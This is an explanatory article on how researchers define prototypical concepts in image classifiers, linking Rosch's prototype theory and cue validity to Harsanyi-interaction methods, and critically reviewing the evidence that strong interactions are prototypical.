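# Identifying prototypical and non-prototypical concepts in image classifiers

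## What does it mean to call a classifier's concept prototypical?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "mallard" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures by adjusting millions of numerical weights instead of following rules written by people. Inside a trained network, researchers find components that respond to recognisable visual patterns, such as a beak, a striped texture or a stretch of water, and they call these patterns concepts. Some concepts seem central to a class and others incidental. Several research groups have tried to separate the two, and the central ones are often called "prototypical". The word comes from the psychology of categories, where its meaning is fairly settled, but researchers who study classifiers use it in at least three senses.

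### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a grid of about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, a common design, the first layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the picture matches the filter and low elsewhere. Early filters tend to match edges and blobs of colour. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps to match combinations of edges. After enough layers, some maps have high values over a whole eye or a patch of feathers. The final layers combine these maps into one score per class by weighted addition, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

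A layer's activations are the values it holds for one picture. A high activation means that a pattern is present in the picture, but the prediction may not depend on that pattern, because the weights applied to it in later layers may be close to zero. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) therefore work mainly with concept relevance, the share of one prediction that an attribution method assigns to one concept. Their default attribution method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.

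### What counts as a concept

Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept inside a network, as *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges. In practice, they choose among a few definitions.

One option is to look for concepts in the activations of a single layer. If the layer has $n$ neurons, the activations for a picture $\mathbf{x}$ form a list of $n$ numbers, $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. A concept can then be a single neuron, a direction in the space (a fixed mixture of neurons), or a larger subspace. Dreyer and colleagues write the general case as

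$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{U}\,\boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{x})$$

where each column of $\mathbf{U}$ is the direction of one concept and $\boldsymbol{\nu}(\mathbf{x})$ lists how much of each concept the picture contains. They then take the simplest choice, one concept per neuron, because it reproduces the activations exactly. Some other choices of direction only approximate them.

A concept can also be defined in terms of the input. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a set of input variables that jointly affect the output. For example, in the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take it easy" together push a language network towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that joint effect. In a picture, the variables are image regions. The regions that cover a cat's head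 may have a large joint effect on the cat score, while regions at the same positions in a picture of a bus probably form no meaningful pattern and have almost no joint effect. This kind of concept is first defined for a single picture. It is easier to count how often a neuron responds, because the neuron is the same in every picture.

Designers can also build concepts into a network. ProtoPNet, an early and influential example, compares pieces of a picture with learned examples of parts for each class and adds up the evidence from the matches, so the explanation is a step in the computation. Such methods are ante-hoc, meaning that the network has to be designed and trained around them. Post-hoc methods, including those of Ren and of Dreyer, analyse a finished network without retraining it, so they can be applied to networks already in use. However, the analyst has to show separately that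 the explanation is faithful, meaning that the network actually used the concepts that the explanation names.

### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

An older tradition treated a category as a set with a definition, in which everything that meets the definition is an equal member. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues collected evidence that everyday categories do not work like this. People agree strongly about which members are good or poor examples, even where they disagree about where the category ends. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch cites ordinary English as support, since it is natural to call a penguin "technically a bird" but odd to say so of a robin. By prototypes she meant the members that people judge to be the clearest cases of a category.

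In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked what makes something a clear example of its category. They used six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 items in each, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 items in a category. The items had a family resemblance, Wittgenstein's term for overlapping similarities among members that need not all share any one feature. The scores closely followed other people's typicality ratings of the same items, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two.

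In the same study, 15 people per category rated how similar the items in five of the categories were to one another, and a scaling program placed the items in a space so that similar ones lay close together. Items with a high family resemblance score lay near the middle, so they were central in a literal, spatial sense. Typical members also tended to belong less strongly to other categories, so a prototype in this tradition is both representative of its own category and distinct from neighbouring categories.

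None of this proves that people carry an average bird in their heads. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store the individual examples they have met, called exemplars, and compare each new item with those. In their model the evidence that item $i$ belongs to category $j$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{e \in j} s(i,e)}{\sum_{\text{all } e} s(i,e)}$$

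where $s(i,e)$ is the similarity between the item and a stored exemplar $e$. Similarity is a product over dimensions such as colour and shape, and each mismatch multiplies it by a number below one. This makes one close match worth more than two middling ones. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, then an exemplar with one mismatch and another with three give 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, while two exemplars with two mismatches each give only 0.08. A theory that merely adds up matching features would treat the two cases alike. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the exemplar model fitted people's classifications better than the additive theories, a group that included prototype theory.

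Rosch called talk of "the prototype" a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgements of degree, and denied that such judgements settle how the mind represents a category. The same caution applies to classifiers. A researcher can average a network's activations over a thousand pictures of mallards and call the result the mallard prototype, whether or not the network computes anything like it. Some classifiers do use such averages. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (Wang, Yang and Pan, 2024) describes the nearest-centroid classifier, which represents each class by the average of its examples and gives a new picture the label of the closest average. The paper contrasts models of how the members of a class look with discriminative classifiers, which map pictures directly to labels without an explicit model of that kind.

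### Typical members and characteristic features

"Prototypical" can describe a typical member of a category, as a robin is of birds, or a characteristic feature of the category, such as feathers. "Concept" is also ambiguous. Psychologists usually use it for the category itself, such as bird or mammal, while work on classifiers more often uses it for a pattern within the picture, which a psychologist would call a feature, an attribute or a cue. A "prototypical concept" in a classifier is therefore closer to feathers than to the robin. A prototype as Dreyer and colleagues use the term, however, is closer to the robin, because it is a representative prediction with its characteristic mixture of concepts, not a feature or a part.

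Two conditional probabilities describe how a feature relates to a category. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, set them side by side:

- Cue validity, $P(c \mid f)$, is the probability that an object belongs to category $c$, given that it has feature $f$. For wings and birds, it is the chance that a thing with wings is a bird.
- Category validity, $P(f \mid c)$, is the probability that an object has the feature, given that it belongs to the category. It is the chance that a bird has wings.

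Category validity and cue validity can differ widely. In an example from the same article, a third of all newspapers are tabloids. Every newspaper uses black ink, while 90% of tabloids and 60% of newspapers overall have a picture on the cover. Black ink has the highest possible category validity for tabloids, 1, but its cue validity is only 0.33, the same as the share of newspapers that are tabloids. A cover picture has a lower category validity, 0.9, but a higher cue validity, about 0.5 (0.9 × 0.33 / 0.6).

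Cue validity also depends on which categories the classifier has to distinguish. Feathers are almost conclusive evidence of a bird when the other classes are dogs and buses. They barely help to identify the class when every class is a bird species, as in CUB-200, the data set on which Dreyer's group trained some of its networks. The category validity of feathers is the same in both cases.

### Three meanings of "prototypical"

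In research on classifiers, a claim that a concept is prototypical can rest on any of three measurements.

In one sense, a concept is prototypical if removing it changes the class score a great deal. Ren and colleagues use the word this way when they report, from earlier work by their group, that salient interactions "usually represented the prototypical concepts encoded by a DNN". A salient interaction is a set of image regions with a large joint effect. The statement is an empirical claim linking strength to prototypicality, but it is easy to misread as a definition. *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this confusion by using the terms "salient" and "inessential" concepts.

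In one sense, a concept is prototypical if it recurs across many images, as headlights do in pictures of cars. Part-prototype networks, such as ProtoPNet, suit this sense because their learned parts can match many pictures. The share of a class's images that contain a concept is called its category validity. Some researchers count over the whole data set instead, which ranks a part that many classes share above one that appears in every image of a single class.

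In one sense, a concept is prototypical in an image if its contribution to the prediction is close to the class average, and unusual if its contribution is far above or below that average. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with a flamingo photograph in which the network's prediction draws on concepts such as feathers, red colour and water. Compared with a typical flamingo prediction, the feathers contribute about as much as usual, the red colour less and the water more. A small contribution is also typical if the class average is small.

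Two of these have precedents in Rosch's work. Recurrence resembles the weights that Rosch and Mervis gave to attributes, and closeness to the centre resembles the position of typical items in their similarity space. Influence has no direct counterpart there. The closest is cue validity, because a network trained to tell classes apart is likely to rely on cues that separate them, but cue validity is a property of the data rather than of a particular network. Usage in psychology is also somewhat imprecise, and Geeraerts (2006) notes in *Prototype Theory* that linguists who borrowed the notion of prototypicality have had trouble defining it exactly.

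### One photograph sorted three ways

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a mallard on a pond, with the photographer's mark printed in one corner. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last two columns give each concept's share of the relevance in this prediction and its average share across all mallard pictures. Other concepts, such as plumage, make up the rest.

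| Concept | Fall in the mallard score when masked | Mallard pictures that contain it | Share of relevance here | Average share for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2.4 | 95% | 24% | 27% |
| Wing | 0.4 | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Water | 2.6 | 70% | 26% | 12% |
| Photographer's mark | 2.2 | 5% | 22% | 1% |

To sort concepts into prototypical and non-prototypical, we have to choose a threshold for each of these numbers. Here, a concept is prototypical by influence if masking it lowers the score by at least one point, by recurrence if at least half of the class's pictures contain it, and by closeness if its share of relevance is within five percentage points of the class average.

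The beak meets all three criteria because it is influential, common in mallard pictures, and close to its usual contribution. The wing fails only on influence. Nearly every mallard picture shows a wing, but so do pictures of other ducks, and the network makes little use of it. Its contribution is small in this picture, as it usually is. The water is influential and common, but it fails on closeness. It contributes more than twice its usual share, perhaps because the bird is small in the frame, although some reliance on water is normal for the class. The photographer's mark is influential, but it is neither common in mallard pictures nor close to its usual contribution.

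The mark is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the category. Dreyer and colleagues mention watermarks as a known case. If the mark appears on 50 of the 1,000 mallard pictures in the training set and on no other pictures, its cue validity is 1 and its category validity is 0.05. The wing might appear in 900 of the mallard pictures and in 17,100 pictures of other classes, which would give it a cue validity of 0.05 and a category validity of 0.9. Training rewards correct labels, so a network could come to depend on the mark because it is a better clue than the wing in the few pictures that carry it.

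## How does interaction strength separate salient concepts from inessential ones?

Masking the beak in the mallard photograph lowers the class score by 2.4 points. This drop doesn't show whether the network uses the beak on its own or only in combination with the eye next to it. An interaction is the part of the output that depends on the combination. In *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks*, Xu Cheng and colleagues use the size of these interactions to separate a classifier's salient concepts from its inessential ones. They did this to test whether beautiful pictures strengthen the salient concepts and weaken the inessential ones, but the method applies to any picture. Much of the later work on it comes from the same group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

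### From masked pictures to interactions

The method needs a trained classifier and one picture. In its exact form it has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into a grid. Cheng and colleagues use 28 by 28 cells, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 784 cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell is a region, and $N$ is the set of all regions.
2. Choose a subset $L$ of the regions. Leave those regions as they are and mask the others by replacing their pixels with a baseline value that stands for absence, such as a uniform grey.
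3. Run the classifier on the masked picture and record its output, $f(L)$. Repeat this for every subset, including the complete picture, $f(N)$, and the picture with everything masked, $f(\emptyset)$.
4. For each set $S$ of two or more regions, calculate how much of the output depends on having the whole set.

The last step works by subtraction. The total effect of $S$ is $f(S) - f(\emptyset)$. From this, we subtract the effect that each region has alone, $v(\{i\}) = f(\{i\}) - f(\emptyset)$, and the interaction of every smaller group of two or more regions inside $S$. The remainder is the interaction $I(S)$. Cheng and colleagues prove that a single sum over all the subsets $L$ of $S$ gives the same result:

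$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} f(L)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|L|$ are the numbers of regions in $S$ and $L$. The output for a subset is added if the subset lacks an even number of the regions in $S$, and subtracted if it lacks an odd number. For two regions $i$ and $j$, the formula gives $f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\emptyset)$.

Suppose a picture of a dog on a lawn has only three regions: the eyes, the nose and the grass. The table gives made-up scores for the class "dog".

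| Visible regions | Output | Effect specific to this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Eyes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nose | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eyes and nose | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Eyes and grass | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Nose and grass | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Eyes, nose and grass | 5.4 | 0.2 |

The eyes and the nose are each worth 1 point alone but 5 points together, so their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The two pairs that include the grass have interactions of 1.3 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.1 and 1.1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The interaction among all three regions is 5.4 − 5 − 1.3 − 1.1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

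*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), which uses the same measure, lists a property that makes three-way interactions easier to picture. When a region is added to a set, the interaction of the larger set equals the original set's interaction with that region visible, minus its interaction with that region masked. With the grass visible throughout, the interaction between the eyes and the nose is 5.4 − 1.3 − 1.1 + 0.2 = 3.2. With the grass masked, it is 3.0. The three-way value of 0.2 is therefore the amount by which the grass strengthens the interaction between the eyes and the nose.

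Game theorists call $I(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963. In a cooperative game, each group of players can earn a payout, and the group's dividend is the part it earns only if all its members participate. In an image classifier, the players are image regions and the payout is the network's output.

The interactions and the effects of single regions add up to the full output:

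$$f(N) = f(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in N} v(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \subseteq N,\ |S| \geq 2} I(S)$$

In the example, 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 3 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 5.4. The same kind of sum gives the output for every masked version of the picture, such as 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 for the eyes and the grass. Ren and colleagues prove that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of joint effects that reproduces all the masked outputs this way, and they treat this as evidence that the measure is faithful to the network.

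However, the match follows from algebra. A picture with $n$ regions has $2^n$ masked versions, and the formula converts the network's $2^n$ outputs for them into $2^n$ effects, from which the outputs can be recovered. This would work equally well for a network with random weights, so the match alone is no evidence that the network works with units such as "eyes and nose". How unevenly strength is spread across the effects is more informative, because a few strong effects among very many weak ones would at least allow a short description of what the network does.

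### Sorting the interactions

Cheng and colleagues call a concept salient if $|I(S)|$ is large and inessential if it is negligible. Their concepts are shapes and textures, which need not have a name or a meaning for people. In the dog example, the pair of eyes and nose is salient, and the other three combinations are inessential under any threshold between 0.2 and 3. In real pictures, Cheng and colleagues observe a few strong interactions and very many weak ones, mostly between unrelated cells. For example, they consider the combination of grass and a flower inessential in a picture of a dog.

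The definition doesn't set a specific threshold. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) count an interaction as salient if $|I(S)| > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a free parameter. Ren and colleagues instead discard interactions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least damages the reconstruction of the masked outputs. For most of their networks, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate these outputs well.

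There is also a theoretical argument for expecting few strong interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, derive this result from three conditions:

- The output has no derivatives above some order $M$ that is much smaller than the number of regions. This rules out effects that depend on very many regions at once.
- On average, the network becomes more confident as more of the picture becomes visible.
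- Its confidence does not fall too steeply when parts of the picture are hidden.

The paper acknowledges that the second condition may fail if many regions show background, such as grass or sky. Its remedy is to include only regions related to the class, such as those on the object. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to separate central from peripheral concepts, because it removes many of the likely peripheral ones before measurement.

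The definition also excludes single regions, however strong their effects, because Cheng and colleagues require $S$ to have at least two members. Ren and colleagues do count single regions. The difference is probably small on a fine grid, where most object parts cover several cells, but it matters when an analyst uses a few large regions. For example, if one region covers a dog's whole head, the head's effect does not count as an interaction under Cheng and colleagues' definition.

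Interaction strength also depends on the choice of output. Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns it. If the log-odds are −4 with two regions masked and unmasking each region adds 3, the four values are −4, −1, −1 and 2. The interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the regions are independent in log-odds. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, which give a strong interaction of 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36 between the same regions.

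### Negative interactions and substitutes

An interaction is negative if the regions add less together than the sum of their separate effects, for example when either region is sufficient alone. Suppose a dog's score rises by 3 points if either of its eyes is visible, and no further if both are. If each eye is a region, their interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. Its absolute value is the same as for the eyes and the nose in the earlier example, so both pairs are equally salient. However, the two eyes are substitutes for each other, while the eyes and the nose are much more useful together.

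Negative interactions can have other causes too. In a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, Ren and colleagues measured an effect of about −13.5 for the words "not" and "smart", because "not" reverses the meaning of "smart". Sorting by $|I(S)|$ does not distinguish between substitution, reversal and mutual support. To find out what a salient concept does, an analyst has to look at the sign of the interaction, and then at the individual outputs used to compute it.

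Substitutes also inflate the number of concepts. If any one of $k$ regions is enough to produce the full effect, the formula yields $2^k - 1$ effects of equal strength, with signs that alternate with the size of the set. Under the single rule "at least one flower", a picture with five interchangeable flowers would have 31 such effects, 26 of them interactions between two or more flowers.

Later work from the group therefore uses two kinds of interaction. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, keep the Harsanyi dividend as the AND interaction, whose effect appears only if every member of the set is present. They add an OR interaction, whose effect appears if at least one member is present. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", in which either word is enough to signal a negative opinion.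 For a non-empty set $S$, the OR interaction is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} f(N \setminus L)$$

where $N \setminus L$ means all the regions except those in $L$. The analyst now starts from the complete picture and masks parts of $S$, while everything outside $S$ stays visible. If the two eyes are the only regions, their OR interaction is −(0 − 3 − 3 + 3) = 3, and the separate OR effect of each eye is zero. A single OR interaction of 3 replaces two separate effects of 3 and an interaction of −3.

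It is difficult to decide which part of the output to explain with AND interactions and which with OR interactions, because many divisions reproduce the outputs equally well. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five binary variables. One of its terms is "$x_4$ or $x_5$", which equals $x_4 + x_5 - (x_4 \text{ and } x_5)$. We can therefore describe the whole function exactly either with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or with six AND interactions and no OR interaction.

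Li and Zhang choose the division with the smallest total strength, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the AND and OR effects. This favours short explanations. They can shorten the explanation further by allowing an error in each output of up to 5% of the difference between $f(N)$ and $f(\emptyset)$. However, there may be more than one best division, and a numerical search can stop at different answers. Chen and colleagues ran such a search twice on the same sentence and language network, with different starting values, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run. Only 21% of these interactions were common to both runs.

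This test used text, and the overlap could be higher or lower for pictures. The result is still a serious problem for treating a list of salient interactions as a list of the network's concepts, since neither the network nor the input changed between runs. Chen and colleagues respond by searching for interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task. This makes the list more stable but changes the question, because the list now leaves out any concept that only one network uses.

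### The cost of an exact calculation

The full calculation requires an output for every subset of regions, and each additional region doubles the number of subsets. Twenty regions have about a million subsets, which would take about 17 minutes at 1,000 masked pictures per second. Thirty regions have about a billion, which would take about 12 days. The 784 cells of the 28 by 28 grid have around $10^{236}$ subsets, so no computer could enumerate them.

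A single interaction takes much less computation, because a set of $k$ regions has only $2^k$ subsets, but the analyst has to know which sets to examine. The grid contains 306,936 pairs of cells and about 80 million triples, and a part such as a dog's head may cover dozens of cells. Large sets are also less reliable. The interaction of ten regions is a sum of 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so small errors in the outputs can add up to a large error in the interaction. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by the group in which small amounts of input noise changed the interactions among many variables.

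Using fewer and larger regions can reduce the computation. Ren and colleagues manually divided each handwritten digit into eight connected parts, which requires only 256 masked versions. They did the same with the parts of faces in a data set of celebrity photographs, and the calculation then took about four seconds. They also suggest ignoring interactions between distant parts of a picture.

These savings depend on assumptions about where the concepts are. A person who draws a region around an eye has already decided that the eye is a unit, so the method cannot show whether the network treats it as one. Leaving out distant parts removes many combinations of an object with its background, which are obvious candidates for peripheral concepts.

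### Marginal effects as a substitute

Cheng and colleagues keep the 784 cells and replace the interactions with a quantity that needs only two runs of the network. For a region $i$ and a set $L$ of other regions, which they call the context, the marginal effect of $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ becomes visible:

$$\Delta f(i, L) = f(L \cup \{i\}) - f(L)$$

A weighted average of this quantity over all contexts is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total payout fairly among players. Cheng and colleagues prove that each marginal effect is itself a sum of interactions:

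$$\Delta f(i, L) = v(\{i\}) + \sum_{L' \subseteq L,\ L' \neq \emptyset} I(L' \cup \{i\})$$

A region's marginal effect consists of its own effect and all of its interactions with members of the context. The researchers therefore reason that a large marginal effect usually contains a salient interaction and that a small one contains only inessential interactions. They rank the marginal effects by size, label the lowest 60% inessential and the highest 15% salient, and leave the middle 25% unassigned.

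Cheng and colleagues chose these percentages because the distribution has a long tail, with many small effects and a few very large ones. They use only contexts that contain at most half the regions. Larger contexts add more interactions to each sum, which makes small sums rarer, and tend to bring in large-scale patterns such as the background. Even with this limit, there are too many contexts to try them all, so any calculation must use a sample.

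In their work, a computer program uses the ranking to adjust the hue, saturation, brightness and sharpness of a picture so that the salient marginal effects grow and the inessential ones shrink. A rough division into strong and weak effects may be enough for this, and the program does not need a list of individual concepts. The substitute is less suitable for finding out which concepts a classifier has.

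The percentages fix the size of the groups in advance, so 15% of a network's marginal effects would count as salient even if they were all almost equal. The sorted groups therefore provide no evidence that the network has a small number of strong concepts.

The marginal effects in the dog example illustrate another problem. The table shows the six cases in which one region joins one other.

| Region added | Context | Marginal effect | Region's own effect | Interaction |
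|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Nose | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Nose | Eyes | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Eyes | Grass | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Nose | Grass | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Grass | Eyes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass | Nose | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The interaction between the eyes and the grass has a strength of 0.1 in both directions. The marginal effect is 1.1 when we add the eyes to the grass, but 0.3 when we add the grass to the eyes. Most of the difference comes from the eyes' own effect. A region that is influential on its own can therefore make its weak combinations look salient.

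Interactions can also cancel against other terms in the sum. In the example where either eye can stand in for the other, the second eye has its own effect of 3 and an interaction of −3 with the first, so its marginal effect is zero when the first eye is visible. The substitute method would label this case inessential, while the exact method finds a strong interaction. The same can happen when a region has a strong positive interaction with one part of the context and an equally strong negative interaction with another.

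This is hard to rule out because each sum includes so many interactions. If the context contains 78 cells, a tenth of the grid, a single marginal effect includes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ interactions. A "salient" label applies to the whole sum, and the ranking does not identify which set of regions is responsible for it.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues use the activations of an inner layer as $f$ instead of the class score. They take these activations after the final pooling step in the network ResNet-18 and from the first fully connected layer in the network VGG-16. This is more efficient because thousands of activations give the program that adjusts the picture more information than a single score. A marginal effect is then a list of changes, one for each neuron, and they rank these effects by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

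As with high activations, large changes in an inner layer need not affect the class score. Suppose the ResNet-18 layer that feeds directly into the class scores had only two neurons, with weights of 0 and 1 for the class "dog". A change of (4, 0) in the activations has length 4 but no effect on the dog score, while a change of (0, 1) has length 1 but raises the score by one point. Ranking image regions by the length of the change they cause therefore doesn't show which class, if any, they support. Length also ignores direction, so a region that lowers the dog score can rank as high as one that raises it.

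### Comparison with the Shapley interaction index

A common alternative to the Harsanyi dividend is the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. The Harsanyi dividend measures the interaction of a set while all the other regions are masked. The index takes a weighted average of that interaction over all the contexts in which the other regions could be visible. Ren, Gao and colleagues give its relation to the Harsanyi dividend:

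$$I_{\text{index}}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq N \setminus A} \frac{I(A \cup B)}{1+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of interest, and $B$ runs over every set of other regions, including the empty one.

For the eyes and the nose, the index is 3 + 0.2/2 = 3.1, halfway between their interaction without the grass and with it. For the nose and the grass, the index is −0.1 + 0.2/2 = 0, so their weak negative interaction disappears.

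Unlike the Harsanyi dividends, the index's values do not generally add up to the outputs for masked pictures. Ren and colleagues also compared the two measures on artificial functions such as $x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$, in which each product counts as one true pattern. They scored each measure by the number of patterns its list shared with the true list, divided by the number of patterns on either list. The Harsanyi dividend scored 1.00 and the index 0.61.

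This result was predictable, because the Harsanyi dividends of such a function are exactly the coefficients of its products. The test confirms that the calculation works, but gives little reason to prefer either measure for photographs. One argument for the index is that a dog's eyes and nose on an otherwise blank canvas are an unusual input, while the index averages over contexts that include pictures in which most of the dog is visible.

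### What stands in for a missing region

Both measures depend on the values that replace the masked regions. Ren and colleagues list three common options: the average value over the data set, zero (black in their digit images), and a blurred version of the original image. Cheng and colleagues do not state which value they use, but they follow an earlier paper on masking that Ren and colleagues list under average values.

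Any fixed baseline colour hides some concepts. If region $i$ already matches the baseline, masking it changes nothing, so $f(L \cup \{i\}) = f(L)$ for every context $L$, and every interaction that includes the region is exactly zero. With a black baseline, for example, the plumage of a completely black bird cannot belong to any salient concept, even if the network relies on it to recognise the species.

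Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose a picture has only two regions, the eyes and the nose, and scores 5 when both are visible. With a grey baseline, the score might be 0 with both regions masked and 1 with only one visible. The interaction is then 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, which means the regions support each other. With a blurred baseline, the network may still partly recognise a masked region, so the score might be 2 with both regions blurred and 4 with only one sharp. The interaction is then 5 − 4 − 4 + 2 = −1, which means the regions partly replace each other.

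The effects add up to the recorded outputs whichever baseline the analyst uses, so their sums cannot be used to tell which baseline is right. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2021) instead prefers the baseline values that leave the fewest salient patterns. If a region is truly absent, no pattern that includes it should have an effect, and a poor baseline may also introduce new patterns. The paper justifies its preference by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is the best.

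Ren and colleagues apply this idea by learning the baseline values. They start from the average of each input variable, or from black for handwritten digits, and adjust the values to reduce the total strength of the effects while keeping each value close to its starting point. In a test on tabular data about television news, they limited the squared distance to 1% of each variable's variance, and the learned values produced fewer strong effects than the averages did.

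Without the limit on distance, the simplest explanation would be empty. If the baseline for a picture were the picture itself, masking would change nothing and no salient patterns would remain. A baseline shared by many pictures cannot match all of them, but without the limit it could still move towards colours that hide real concepts.

If an analyst learns the baseline by minimising the number of strong interactions, a small number of strong interactions is not an independent finding about the network. Ren and colleagues themselves describe the choice of the best baseline as an open problem.

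## Is there evidence that strong interactions are prototypical concepts?

Several papers from Quanshi Zhang's group report that strong interactions usually represent prototypical concepts. They cite a study of beauty in photographs for this finding, but that study did not test it. The group has better evidence for a weaker claim, that many strong interactions recur across inputs from the same class and across networks trained for the same task.

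### The origin of the claim

Ren and colleagues make their statement about prototypical concepts in a short survey of the group's earlier work. Three other papers contain nearly the same statement. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, refer to "prototype features". Ren, Gao and colleagues refer to "prototypical visual patterns", and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, refer to "prototypical visual concepts". All three papers cite *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks*, by Xu Cheng and colleagues, so that study is very probably the source of Ren and colleagues' statement too. None of the four statements includes a criterion for what makes a concept prototypical.

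Cheng and colleagues use their own terms, "salient" and "inessential" concepts. They hypothesize that beautiful images strengthen salient concepts in the brain and suppress inessential ones, which may make the images easier to process. They had no rigorous way to separate the two kinds of concept in a brain, so they tested the hypothesis on image classifiers.

The closest example to a prototype is an illustration in which a dog's face is a salient concept. A dog's face is a plausible prototypical concept by any of the usual criteria, but this is a toy example used to explain the definition. It does not show how often salient interactions are parts like a face.

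### What the experiments on beauty measured

All the experiments used networks trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Cheng and colleagues measured marginal effects on an inner layer of these networks instead of the interactions themselves.

In one experiment, they compared attractive and unattractive photographs from two collections, AVA and CUHK-PQ, in which people had already judged the pictures. From AVA they took the photographs with the highest and the lowest scores. They passed both groups through VGG-16, recorded how often effects of each size occurred, and subtracted one distribution from the other:

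$$\tau(\Delta f) = P(\Delta f \mid \text{attractive}) - P(\Delta f \mid \text{unattractive})$$

Large effects usually made up a greater share of the total in attractive photographs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these photographs contain more salient concepts. But the same result could arise if attractive photographs had higher contrast, so that masking any region produced a larger change. The comparison also pools regions from many pictures, so it does not show whether the large effects came from faces, backgrounds or anything else.

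Another experiment compared photographs with blurred copies, on the assumption that blurring removes noise and so makes a picture more pleasing. Small effects made up a greater share of the total in the blurred copies, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a weakening of inessential concepts. However, the shares in each distribution add up to 100%, so a greater share of small effects means a smaller share of larger ones. Blurring may have weakened effects of every size, including the salient ones.

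Cheng and colleagues then revised photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using their program that strengthens large marginal effects and weakens small ones. The revised pictures usually had richer gradations of colour, and often a sharper foreground and a more blurred background. The researchers judge them more beautiful "to some extent" and present before-and-after examples as evidence.

In a variation on this experiment, with ResNet-18 only, the program tended to sharpen the object and blur the background when it worked with small contexts, in which only 10% or 20% of the regions were visible. With 80% or 90% visible, it did the reverse. Cheng and colleagues infer that effects in small contexts mostly reflect details of the object, and that effects in large contexts often reflect the background. They used a box around each object to separate it from its background, so the results give some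 evidence about where strong effects are located. But a concept can lie on the object without being typical of the category, as a metal ring on a mallard's leg does.

None of these experiments measured typicality. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the strength of effects with people's typicality ratings or with how often a concept recurs in a class. They also did not check whether a concept's contribution was close to the class average. They acknowledge that even the hypothesis about beauty needs further verification.

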